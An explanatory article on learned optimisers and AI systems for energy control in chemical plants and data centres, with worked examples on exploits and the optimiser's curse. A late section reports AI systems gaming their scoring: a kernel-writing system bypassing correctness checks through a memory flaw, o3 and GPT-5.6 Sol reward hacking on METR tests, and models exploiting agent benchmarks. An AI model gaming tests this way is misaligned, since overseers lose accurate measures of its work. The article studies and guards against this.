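The German chemical company Evonik uses this method at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that the models draw on more than a million precalculated simulations and produce recommendations within seconds. If each simulation took a minute, a million would take one processor almost two years, or a hundred processors a week. A million simulations can cover every combination of ten values for each of six inputs, but with twelve inputs they can cover only about three values for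 each.

Evonik's models are gray-box models, which *Gray-box modeling for the optimization of chemical processes* (2019) describes as combining physical knowledge with process data. In a distillation column, for example, thermodynamics determines how much heat it takes to boil a tonne of liquid, and a learned part could estimate how well the column separates the mixture. The physical part prevents impossible predictions, such as boiling the liquid without heat, but does not guarantee good predictions for an unfamiliar feed. According to *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026), most surrogate models cover only a narrow range of chemicals and operating conditions.

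One of the two applications separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. Steam heats the column, and a purer product generally takes more steam. An operator who is unsure how a new feed will behave has good reason to use extra steam, because a batch below specification costs more than the steam. The optimiser searches for the lowest steam use that meets the specification. Operators review the result on a dashboard before they change anything.

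Evonik's researchers described the method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. According to *Chemical Processing*, daily steam use was 6% lower on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, and the product stayed within its specifications.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind can show that steam use fell and when, but it cannot show on its own that the dashboard was the cause. For example, a column might use 20 tonnes of steam a day regardless of feed, plus 0.16 tonnes per tonne of feed. At 500 tonnes of feed a day, it uses 100 tonnes of steam. If the feed drops to 475 tonnes, steam use falls to 96 tonnes with no improvement in operation. If measured use were 94 tonnes, two-thirds of the 6% reduction would come from the lower feed. A change in the feed's composition or a newly cleaned heat exchanger could also lower steam use, so a convincing comparison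 has to adjust for all of these.

The 6% saving also depends on both the model's advice and how the operators responded to it. If they ignored half the advice, the model could have saved more. If they paid more attention to steam because a new screen displayed it, any screen displaying steam would have produced part of the saving. The result is still more informative than a simulated saving, because it comes from a working plant whose product had to meet its specification.

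Evonik is developing a way to transfer the results to the control system automatically. An earlier Evonik press release describes a real-time optimisation system that combined plant measurements with market prices and sent the calculated optimum directly to the plant's advanced controls. For now, people do more of the work with the new models than with that earlier system.

A surrogate may not match the simulation, and the simulation may not match the plant. Running more simulations reduces only the first error. Engineers have to compare the predictions with plant measurements to find the second, especially after maintenance or a change of catalyst.

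A second project involving Evonik avoids the slow simulation by learning from plant data. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore in April, in which a model estimates a catalyst's remaining life and lets engineers test what-if scenarios. The software gives advice only. The partners planned to set the baselines and measurement methods during the pilot, and the announcement contains no results.

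### Language-model agents

By 2026, several companies and laboratories were also proposing language models for plant control. LC-Opt, the simulator of Frontier's cooling, includes one of the more detailed designs. Naug and colleagues first train an ordinary reinforcement learning policy in the simulator and record its decisions. They then fine-tune a language model to reproduce those decisions and explain them in plain language. Other language-model agents read the sensors, look for signs of failing equipment and answer operators' questions.

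This adds an interface that an operator can talk to, but the control strategy still comes from the original policy. The explanation also needs care, because a language model can give a plausible reason for an action that doesn't match how the policy produced it. Naug and colleagues also copy the policy into decision trees. An engineer can trace exactly how a small tree gets from a temperature reading to a setting, so it is probably the better choice where someone has to approve the logic.

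Naug and colleagues tested these agents only in the simulator, and companies have mostly announced plans. Chemical Processing lists a plan by Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise for agents that would monitor control systems, improve cybersecurity and optimise energy use. None of these projects has yet produced a measured saving at a real plant. Language models may be more useful outside live control, for instance in program search, where systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve write and improve code that engineers can test before installing it.

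### Matching the method to the plant

The available data usually narrow the choice. A plant that can tolerate small experiments can use a learned predictor or model predictive control (MPC), and MPC is simpler if the equipment responds smoothly. Where experiments are unacceptable, engineers have to rely on a simulation or on records. Before trusting a policy trained on records, they should check how much the settings varied in them. Methods that plan many steps ahead suit plants with storage or slow processes.

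| Method | Data it needs | How it treats limits | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor with search | Weeks or months of plant data with varied settings, plus continuing small experiments | Removes forbidden settings, and any action predicted to break a limit | Plants with many interacting settings, machines that switch on and off, and effects that appear within minutes | The model ignores settings that rarely changed, and its networks agree on the error |
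| MPC | A physical model, or a few hours of safe experiments for a simple learned one | Hard limits on settings, and hard limits or penalties on predicted readings | Equipment that responds smoothly, with ramp limits or useful forecasts | The model fits badly outside its usual conditions |
| RL in a simulator | An accurate simulator that runs fast enough for long training | Mostly penalties, with software to block forbidden settings | Storage and other decisions with delayed effects, if a good simulator exists | The policy works in the simulator and fails on the plant |
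| RL from recorded data | A year or more of records with some variety in the settings | Mostly penalties, plus a preference for actions close to the records | Plants with long records, no simulator and little tolerance for experiments | The policy chooses an untried action because of a false high score |
| Surrogate of a process simulation | A trusted simulation and time to run it many thousands of times | Limits on the predicted product and process conditions, usually with an operator's review | Chemical processes with changing feeds and existing simulations | The feed or the plant moves outside the simulated range |

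## Why learned systems find solutions that engineers did not expect

An optimiser ranks settings by their predicted score, whether or not people normally use them, so the top-ranked settings are sometimes ones that nobody at the plant has tried. In cooling plants, the surprising strategies have mostly relied on physics that engineers have known for decades. Searches over designs and computer programs have also produced a few results that were new to specialists. Other surprises come from flaws in the model or the objective, and these can look just as good at first.

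### How a search leaves the usual settings

In the Google and Trane trial, Luo and colleagues drew the size of each change to a setting from a log-uniform distribution, in which a change of 1–2 °F is as likely as one of 4–8 °F. The system could therefore make both small and large changes to a setting.

People often tune a plant by changing one setting and watching what happens. This fails when two changes help only in combination. Suppose a chiller's compressor uses 200 kW. Each cooling tower's fan uses a fixed 3 kW plus an amount that varies with the cube of its speed and reaches 40 kW at full speed. One tower is running, with its fan at 40% speed. Making the condenser water 4 °F colder would save 12 kW at the compressor but require twice the airflow. The table gives the total power of the compressor and fans.

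| | Present water temperature | 4 °F colder |
|---|---|---|
| One tower | 205.6 kW | 211.5 kW |
| Two towers | 206.6 kW | 199.1 kW |

An engineer who tries the second tower alone sees the total rise by 1 kW, and one who tries colder water alone sees it rise by 6 kW. Both would probably go back to the old settings. A search that scores combinations can find that making both changes saves 6 kW, if its model has learned both effects. The saving is also easy to miss because the fans use twice as much power as before, which looks like a fault to anyone who checks only the towers.

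An optimiser can also respond to conditions too rare to justify a rule. If cold weather and high load coincide in an unusual way for 60 hours a year, and better settings would save 50 kW, the yearly saving is 3,000 kWh, worth $240 at $80 per MWh. That is less than it would cost to have an engineer write and test a rule, but an optimiser searches for better settings in those hours anyway. However, 60 hours supply only 720 of the roughly 105,000 five-minute readings in a year, so the model's predictions are also least reliable there.

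These opportunities shrink when the plant is busy. In the trial, the learning system saved more in cool weather and at low loads than in hot weather and at high loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running close to its maximum capacity leaves the system fewer choices.

### Spreading the load over more machines

According to DeepMind, Google's data centre operators learned from their AI advisory system to spread the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. Using less equipment made sense when fans had only one speed, because adding a second fan doubled the power, but variable-speed motors changed that.

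Fan power rises with the cube of speed because airflow is proportional to speed, the pressure needed to push air along a given path rises with the square of the airflow, and power is airflow multiplied by pressure. Two fans at half speed therefore use a quarter of the power of one at full speed, and three at a third of full speed would use a ninth. Real machines also use some power that doesn't depend on speed, so running every fan doesn't always use the least power. The next table uses the fans from the earlier example, with 3 kW of fixed power each.

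| Airflow needed, as a share of one fan's maximum | One fan | Two fans | Three fans | Four fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 kW | 16 kW | 13.4 kW | 14.5 kW |
| 50% | 8 kW | 7.3 kW | 9.6 kW | 12.3 kW |
| 25% | 3.6 kW | 6.2 kW | 9.1 kW | 12 kW |

The best number falls from three fans to two and then to one as the plant needs less air.

The cube law also assumes that each machine has its own path for the air or water. Two pumps feeding the same long pipe save much less than two separate towers, because the full flow still has to pass through that pipe and needs nearly the same pressure as with one pump.

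Chillers have a similar trade-off, which is why two used more energy than one at 200 tons in the trial but less at 800. A simple invented formula for one chiller's power in kilowatts, where L is its load in tons, behaves the same way:

power = 40 + 0.3L + 0.0003L²

The 40 kW is the base power of a running chiller. The squared term accounts for the larger temperature difference needed to move more heat through the same heat exchangers, which increases the compressor's power use per ton. At 200 tons, one chiller uses 112 kW and two sharing the load use 146 kW. At 800 tons, one uses 472 kW and two use 416 kW. Both options use the same power at about 516 tons, where the saving from sharing the load equals the second chiller's base power.

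Spreading the load was new to Google's operators but not to engineers, since the cube law is in any textbook on fans. Handwritten rules decided how many chillers ran, so the learning system did not discover the trade-off between chillers either. A learned system is useful here because it can estimate where the lines cross for a particular plant on a particular day.

### Colder water

DeepMind quotes a Google data centre operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who was impressed that the system learned to use winter weather to "produce colder than normal water". He said this reduced the energy needed to cool the data centre.

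The likely explanation is that on a cold day, the wet-bulb temperature is far below the water temperature the plant needs, so the towers can make the water colder with little extra fan power. Colder water absorbs more heat per litre. If water enters at 15 °C instead of 18 °C and still leaves at 25 °C, it warms by 10 °C instead of 7 °C, and the plant needs 30% less of it. Pumps that follow the cube law would then use about a third of their previous power (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If the compressors are running, colder condenser water also reduces their work. DeepMind does not give the temperatures or name the machines that saved energy.

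The benefit Gao reported from warmer water is consistent with this. Cooling water to 15 °C takes hardly any fan power when the wet-bulb temperature is 0 °C, but a great deal when it is 13 °C. A single rule such as "colder is better" would therefore waste energy for part of the year.

Fuenffinger added that AI, unlike rules, gets better over time. The Google and Trane trial gives this some support, because the saving at one site grew during the experiment. But Luo and colleagues list three possible causes, of which only the first is learning: more training data, software fixes made during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for optimisation.

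The Google and Trane system also made colder condenser water, using more power at the towers to save a larger amount at the chillers. Trane's rules held the condenser water setpoint constant in the data that Luo and colleagues examined. To check that colder water helped, the team compared moments with similar wet-bulb temperatures, cooling loads, supply water temperatures and numbers of chillers running, and found that lower setpoints went with lower total power. Only a few data points met all these conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because the physics predicts the same result.

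Plant engineers also knew about this trade-off, and the common rule that ties the condenser water temperature to the wet-bulb temperature is a rough attempt to manage it. The learning system improved on the rule's numbers by also accounting for the load and which machines were running.

### A policy that tolerated miscalibrated sensors

In the trial, each chiller used a temperature sensor on the water leaving it to hold its setpoint. A separate sensor on the shared supply pipe checked whether the water stayed at or below the 45 °F limit. The two sensors should have read almost the same, but Luo and colleagues found that one chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one on the pipe.

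With a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller therefore produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43 °F, colder than the limit required. The learning system raised the setpoint to 47 °F, and the pipe sensor read 45 °F. By the rule of thumb that each degree saves 1.5% of the compressor's energy, this would save about 3%.

The system had learned from the data which pipe reading followed each setpoint, and it chose the highest setpoint predicted to stay within the limit, so it did not need to work out which sensor was wrong. An engineer looking only at the limit and the setpoint would have thought 47 °F was a mistake.

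This was a real improvement only if the pipe sensor was accurate. In that case, the plant had stopped overcooling its water. If the sensor read 2 °F too low, the building received water at 47 °F and the limit no longer worked as intended. A technician could check the sensor in minutes with a reference thermometer.

The correction also becomes wrong as soon as a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, because a setpoint of 47 °F then produces water at 47 °F. The daily retraining used all the data collected so far, so records from before the repair could outweigh the new ones for some time. Engineers should therefore treat a learned correction like this as a reason to repair the sensor, and tell whoever maintains the model when they do.

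### Searching over designs and programs

A search can also produce a finished object that people test before using it. An early example is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The antenna is a short wire with several odd bends, like a damaged paper clip. An engineer would normally start from a familiar shape, such as a helix, and adjust its dimensions.

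NASA's software started with random antenna shapes. NASA scientist Jason Lohn told SpaceNews that the team specified the performance they wanted, and the computer kept the designs that came closest and refined them. The first search took about ten hours. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms, which described the antenna's shape in different ways and scored it by different formulas, and built the best design from each. When the mission's requirements changed during flight-qualification testing, the team had to make only small changes to the algorithms. An engineer working by hand might have had to start again from a different shape.

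The antenna relied on ordinary physics, but its shape was new to antenna engineers. NASA did not need a simple explanation for each bend, because it could build the antenna and measure whether it met the requirements.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes two main parts: a generator, made of language models, that alters the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop in more detail:

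1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version.
2. The software picks an earlier program from a database, along with others to serve as inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many proposals, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
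4. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with small, easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the single best, and the loop repeats.

When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier changes, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. One successful program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices needed 15 successive changes. It led to a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

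Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, so most of its results were not new. In chip design, the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The paper says that a design tool used later in the process had independently found the same improvement.

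### A scheduling rule for data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-documented industrial result is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with free processors but no free memory can't accept another job, so its processors are stranded. The rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg prefers the machine with the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

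Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines that the job would fill evenly.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 16 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.5 and the score is −5.8. The rule places the job on A, and a second identical job would fill it exactly. Two such jobs on B would use up its memory and leave 16 processors unusable.

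The terms c and m also favour emptier machines. A machine with 40 processors and 160 GB free scores −2.1, better than A. Best fit, a familiar rule for packing problems, does the opposite and puts each item in the fullest container with room for it. The new rule suits Google's mix of jobs and machines, so it might work badly elsewhere.

The team evolved the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads the search had not used. They then installed it throughout Google's data centres, where they measured an average recovery of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, in line with the simulation. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues did not measure an energy saving, but in the earlier example of a data centre whose computers draw 10 MW, 0.7% would be about 70 kW if the recovered capacity replaced other machines.

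This problem was easier than optimising a chemical plant for two reasons. Borg had already checked that each machine could run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to a machine without room for it. The simulator also mostly had to add up processors and memory, which is much easier than predicting how a dirty heat exchanger will perform in hot weather. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning partly because it performed better, and partly because engineers could read and debug the resulting code and predict what it would do.

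### Results from industry and power grids in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a result on AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each power station should generate at the lowest cost without overloading lines or breaking voltage limits. Exact calculations are slow, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the answer. Google's network gave a feasible answer, one that satisfies all the limits, in 14% of cases before AlphaEvolve improved it and in over 88% afterwards.

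In 1,000 cases, the number of plans a grid operator would need to correct or reject would fall from 860 to fewer than 120. But a feasible plan can still be expensive, and Google DeepMind gives no cost figures. It also compares the network with an earlier version of Google's own, not with the software grid operators use. Kohli, a chief scientist at Google, describes the benefit to power grids as potential shown in simulations.

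Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the announcement, includes customers' accounts. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% over an already optimised method, saving more than 15,000 km of travel a year. The chemical company BASF used the system to model its supply network, including its planners' decisions, after several earlier attempts had failed. Google says this improved BASF's planning and forecasting models by over 80%, but doesn't say what the percentage measures. The chipmaker Infineon reports only that its first experiments were positive.

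The seller published these accounts, and none reports an energy saving at a process plant. They do suggest that the method works on industrial problems where a computer can score each attempt. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which rules out much of plant engineering unless a good simulator exists.

Researchers at Old Dominion University report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mathematical model of ageing from the 1990s without knowledge of the literature. However, AlphaEvolve's language models were trained on so much text that their training data may well have included the ageing model. This hardly matters to a plant manager, because an old idea that nobody on site has applied saves as much energy as a new one.

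People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. The director of engineering at the software company JetBrains says its engineers still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision".

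### Examining a surprising recommendation

An engineer who receives a strange recommendation should first find out which part of it matters. This is easy to do with a model, by returning one setting at a time to its old value and checking how much of the predicted saving disappears, then repeating this with pairs. In the example with two towers and colder water, returning either setting to its old value removes the whole saving, so the engineer has to explain them together.

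The next step is to find a physical reason. Here, colder condenser water would reduce the compressor's work, and a second tower would help produce it with little fan energy because both fans can run slowly. A maintenance technician may instead suggest an equipment fault, such as a bad sensor or a valve that doesn't close.

A good reason predicts more than the total saving. If this one is right, several other readings should change as well:

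| Reading | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Compressor power | Falls by about 12 kW |
| Tower fan power | Rises from about 6 to 11 kW |
| Refrigerant pressure in the condenser | Falls |
| Cooling delivered to the building | Stays the same |
| Saving with the compressors off | Disappears |

The engineer should write these predictions down before the test. If total power falls but the compressor uses as much as before, the explanation is wrong. If the plant delivers less cooling, some of the saving comes from doing less work.

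The test should begin with a small change, in mild weather, with an operator watching. Colder condenser water can affect a chiller's lubrication, so the operator should know in advance the oil pressure at which to stop the test. A step of 1 °F is enough to see whether the compressor and the refrigerant respond in the right direction.

A first step of 1 °F is probably too small to confirm the saving. If the required airflow rises in proportion, that step saves only about 1.3 kW, a fifth of the saving at 4 °F, and confirming an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many readings. The engineer can use the small steps to check for harm, then measure the saving at the full 4 °F by alternating between the old and new settings in similar weather and at similar loads. If half-hour averages of total power have a standard deviation of 5 kW, eight half-hours on each setting give a standard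 error of 2.5 kW for the difference, so a saving of 6 kW would be distinguishable from noise, though only narrowly.

Some solutions work well even though no one can explain why. NASA could accept such an antenna because it knew the requirements and could test the antenna against them. A plant will face weather, loads and breakdowns that no short test includes, and knowing the physical reason a strategy works helps an engineer judge whether it will still work in those conditions. If no one can find that reason, the plant should use the strategy only under conditions similar to those tested.

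Once engineers have confirmed why a solution works, they can also use the reason to improve the old rules. With the fans in this example, two towers use less power than one whenever a single fan would have to run above about 46% of full speed. An engineer can add that threshold to the rule-based controller, which then keeps part of the saving even when the optimiser is off.

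## Telling a real improvement from an exploit

A surprising setting may really save energy, or it may be an exploit, which scores well only because of a flaw in the model, the measurement or the objective. To decide which, an engineer can ask whether the setting would still beat the current ones once the flaw is corrected.

### Where a false saving comes from

The saving an optimiser claims can differ from the benefit to the plant's owner for several reasons:

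claimed saving = real benefit + model error + measurement error + uncounted cost

Suppose an optimiser recommends warmer chilled water and predicts a saving of 40 kW. The plant's meter then shows a saving of only 30 kW, 10 kW less than the model predicted. A more accurate meter shows 22 kW, so the plant's meter overstated the saving by 8 kW. The warmer water also makes the building's fans use 15 kW more, which an objective limited to the chiller plant does not count. The building still uses 7 kW less overall, so the recommendation is a real improvement, though much smaller than predicted. If the fans used 25 kW more instead, the building would use 3 kW more overall and the recommendation would be an exploit.

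In a model exploit, the prediction is wrong, so the predicted saving does not appear on the meter. In a measurement exploit, the saving appears on the meter but not on the electricity bill. An objective exploit achieves the saving that the objective measures, but only by worsening a variable it omits, such as humidity or spare capacity.

### How selection creates a false saving

Suppose 100,000 candidate settings would all use 400 kW, and each prediction of power use has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2%, or 8 kW. On average, the lowest of the 100,000 predictions is 4.4 standard deviations too low. The setting with that prediction therefore appears to use about 365 kW, a saving of almost 9%, although it would save nothing.

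Each of these predictions is unbiased, as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the lowest introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler show in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when it is clearly better than the rest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. The average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations if all three are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of an error in its simulation. The shortfall is therefore largest among nearly equal settings, which are common near the optimum because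 energy use hardly changes there from one setting to the next.

The next table adds a case in which the settings' real savings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. The prediction errors are still 2%.

| Candidates searched | Apparent saving if all are equally good | Predicted saving if they differ | Real saving if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
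| 100,000 | 8.8% | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The search ranks settings by real saving plus error and cannot separate the two, so it finds settings that are high in both. Searching 100,000 candidates instead of 100 nearly doubles the real saving but also increases the exaggeration from 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

Software bugs can do more damage than ordinary prediction errors, because a bug can produce a false saving larger than physics allows. Suppose one setting in 50,000 triggers a bug that makes the plant appear to use no energy. Any search that includes such a setting will select it over settings that offer real savings. A search of 100 random settings has a 0.2% chance of including one of these faulty settings, while a search of 100,000 has an 86% chance.

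### Correlated errors

Real prediction errors are rarely independent. If the model underestimates the compressor's power by 3% at every setting, the ranking of the settings stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between settings can affect which one the optimiser chooses. If the errors at any two settings have a correlation of 0.9, the apparent saving is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32, which reduces it from 8.8% to 2.8%.

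This works only if the engineer compares the model's prediction for the winning settings with its prediction for the present ones. Comparing a prediction with the meter reading instead brings back the shared error, which adds a false 3% saving to every setting, including the present one.

A plant model's errors are usually most similar for neighbouring settings, so the search may in effect be choosing among a few hundred separate errors instead of 100,000. But a shared error can make a whole region of settings look better than it is. If an engineer changes a setting slightly and the predicted saving barely changes, the saving may be real or the neighbouring settings may share the same error.

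### What an uncertainty penalty can correct

The system in the Google and Trane trial penalised uncertain predictions by one standard deviation. If every candidate is equally uncertain, the penalty is the same for all of them and doesn't change which one is chosen. In the example with 100,000 equal settings, the chosen setting would still look 3.4 standard deviations better than it is after the penalty.

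The penalty is more useful when some predictions are much less certain than others, though subtracting one standard deviation may still not be enough. Suppose the predicted saving is 9% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 4%, and 3% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 1%. After the penalty, A still ranks higher, with 5% against 2% for B.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what people had reason to expect beforehand. If the expected saving is zero and everything follows a normal distribution, the adjustment is:

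adjusted saving = predicted saving × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of the real savings across settings, and E is the variance of the prediction error. If real savings have a standard deviation of 1%, A's prediction shrinks to 0.5% (9 × 1/17) and B's to 1.5% (3 × 1/2), so B is the better choice. Applying the same formula to the 9.8% in the table gives the real 2.0%.

Operators can estimate the shrinkage from the plant's own history. If past recommendations were predicted to save 8% on average and actually saved 2%, a new one predicted to save 8% will probably save about 2%, as long as the model and the kind of recommendation haven't changed much.

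The penalty in the trial was based on disagreement among ten networks, so it would fail whenever they all made the same error, for instance after learning from a power meter that reads 10% low. It also can't detect an exploit of the objective, because the networks may predict energy use perfectly while the building becomes damp.

### Exploits in simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, the kind of search that produced NASA's antenna. The collection includes only the best of 90 submissions, so it shows how exploits arise but not how often.

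Several cases depended on how a simulator divides time into steps. Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator whose simple method of calculating motion worked well at normal speeds but accumulated errors in fast movements. Some creatures gained speed from these errors by quickly twitching small body parts. In a later project, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. The search produced creatures with very few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes moved the creatures along.

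A plant simulator could have a similar weakness. If it checked the water temperature only every 15 minutes, an optimiser could settle on a pattern that broke the limit between checks.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost immediately, the search found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied forces so large that their values overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

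Correcting one flaw does not make the rest of a model reliable. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to prevent this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The collection also includes cases where a search exploited its measurement or its objective. A program that repairs other programs scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. In another project, a search designed a lens system that scored twice as well as earlier solutions. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, and nobody had set a maximum thickness.

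Cooling controllers have behaved similarly. Controllers in DeepMind's simulator ran no chillers, and two in Zhan and colleagues' test room let the air get too warm. Engineers could detect both problems with a thermometer, but a humidity problem or a slow increase in wear would be harder to notice.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Testing on real equipment removes simulator errors, but a search can still produce a result that depends on the specific equipment used. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used digital evolution to configure a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It could use only 100 cells and had no clock, even though the tones repeat every 1 ms and 0.1 ms, far longer than the few nanoseconds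 each cell takes to react.

Each generation contained 50 configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference in average output voltage. The search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation gave the same voltage whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. Thompson also had to calibrate the measurement, because otherwise small errors in the voltage averaging gave a useful score to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on those circuits.

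The final circuit appeared to do the task perfectly, using only 32 cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked over the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during the search, but made some errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the best configuration to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance there. He expected similar problems on other chips and proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

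Whether this was an exploit depends on what the circuit was for. It succeeded as a solution for one chip in one laboratory, but the score didn't measure whether it worked on other chips, which would matter if a factory were to make thousands of them. A plant optimiser could likewise find a strategy that works only because one chiller has a leaking valve. The saving would be real, but it would end when someone repaired the valve.

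### A flawed test for faster GPU code

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sakana AI system in which language models write and improve kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers scored the kernels on KernelBench, 250 tasks that compare each kernel's answer and speed with those of a reference program. In February 2025, they reported that 186 kernels were at least as fast as the reference, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those, and that the speed-up was 50 times or more for a few operations.

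Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Four days after the report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quoted the company's statement that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness in KernelBench that makes this kind of exploit possible. KernelBench ran the reference program before the new kernel, so the kernel could pick up the reference's answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do no calculation among the common exploits. These kernels can pass because the evaluation reads the result from reused memory, which may already contain a correct answer.

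Sakana AI later ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when flawed tasks were excluded. It lists more than 80 flawed tasks. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the flaws exactly.

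One of the excluded results was a kernel that ran 51 times faster than the reference. The task was to multiply a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal. The reference carried out the full multiplication, including all the zeros, while the kernel multiplied each row by a single number. The kernel's method is correct, but any competent programmer would use it, so most of the speed-up came from a poor reference. Similarly, when an optimiser beats badly tuned control rules, the gain comes partly from the poor tuning.

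Another kernel was 124 times faster. Its task included a step called softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task contained only one number, so the share was always 1, and the kernel skipped the earlier calculations and used that value. The answer was correct, but the method would fail on any longer list.

Lange and colleagues responded with a new set of tests that vary the inputs and starting conditions and measure running time in several ways. They also excluded tasks whose correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If a test allows errors of 0.01, a program that always returns zero passes such a task.

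Recent language models exploit fixed scores often enough to affect measurements of their abilities. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model eventually exploited the scoring in every run of one task. Such exploits were over 43 times more common in a set of tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function than in another set, although the tasks also differed in difficulty. METR also estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that this estimate for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the result as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success,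 which is beyond the range METR considers reliable. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks for AI agents and found that leading models could exploit the scoring of 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. Engineers who let a language model improve a control program should therefore prevent it from accessing the scoring code and judge the result on cases the model has not seen.

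### Tests for a suspicious saving

No single test detects every exploit, but engineers can combine several that fail in different ways.

| Test | What an exploit would show | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent meter | The saving appears on the plant's meter but not on the second one | Harm to anything the second meter doesn't measure |
| Energy balance | Heat and power stop adding up, or a machine does better than physics allows | Errors smaller than those of the sensors |
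| Second model | The second model predicts little or no saving | Errors that both models learned from the same data |
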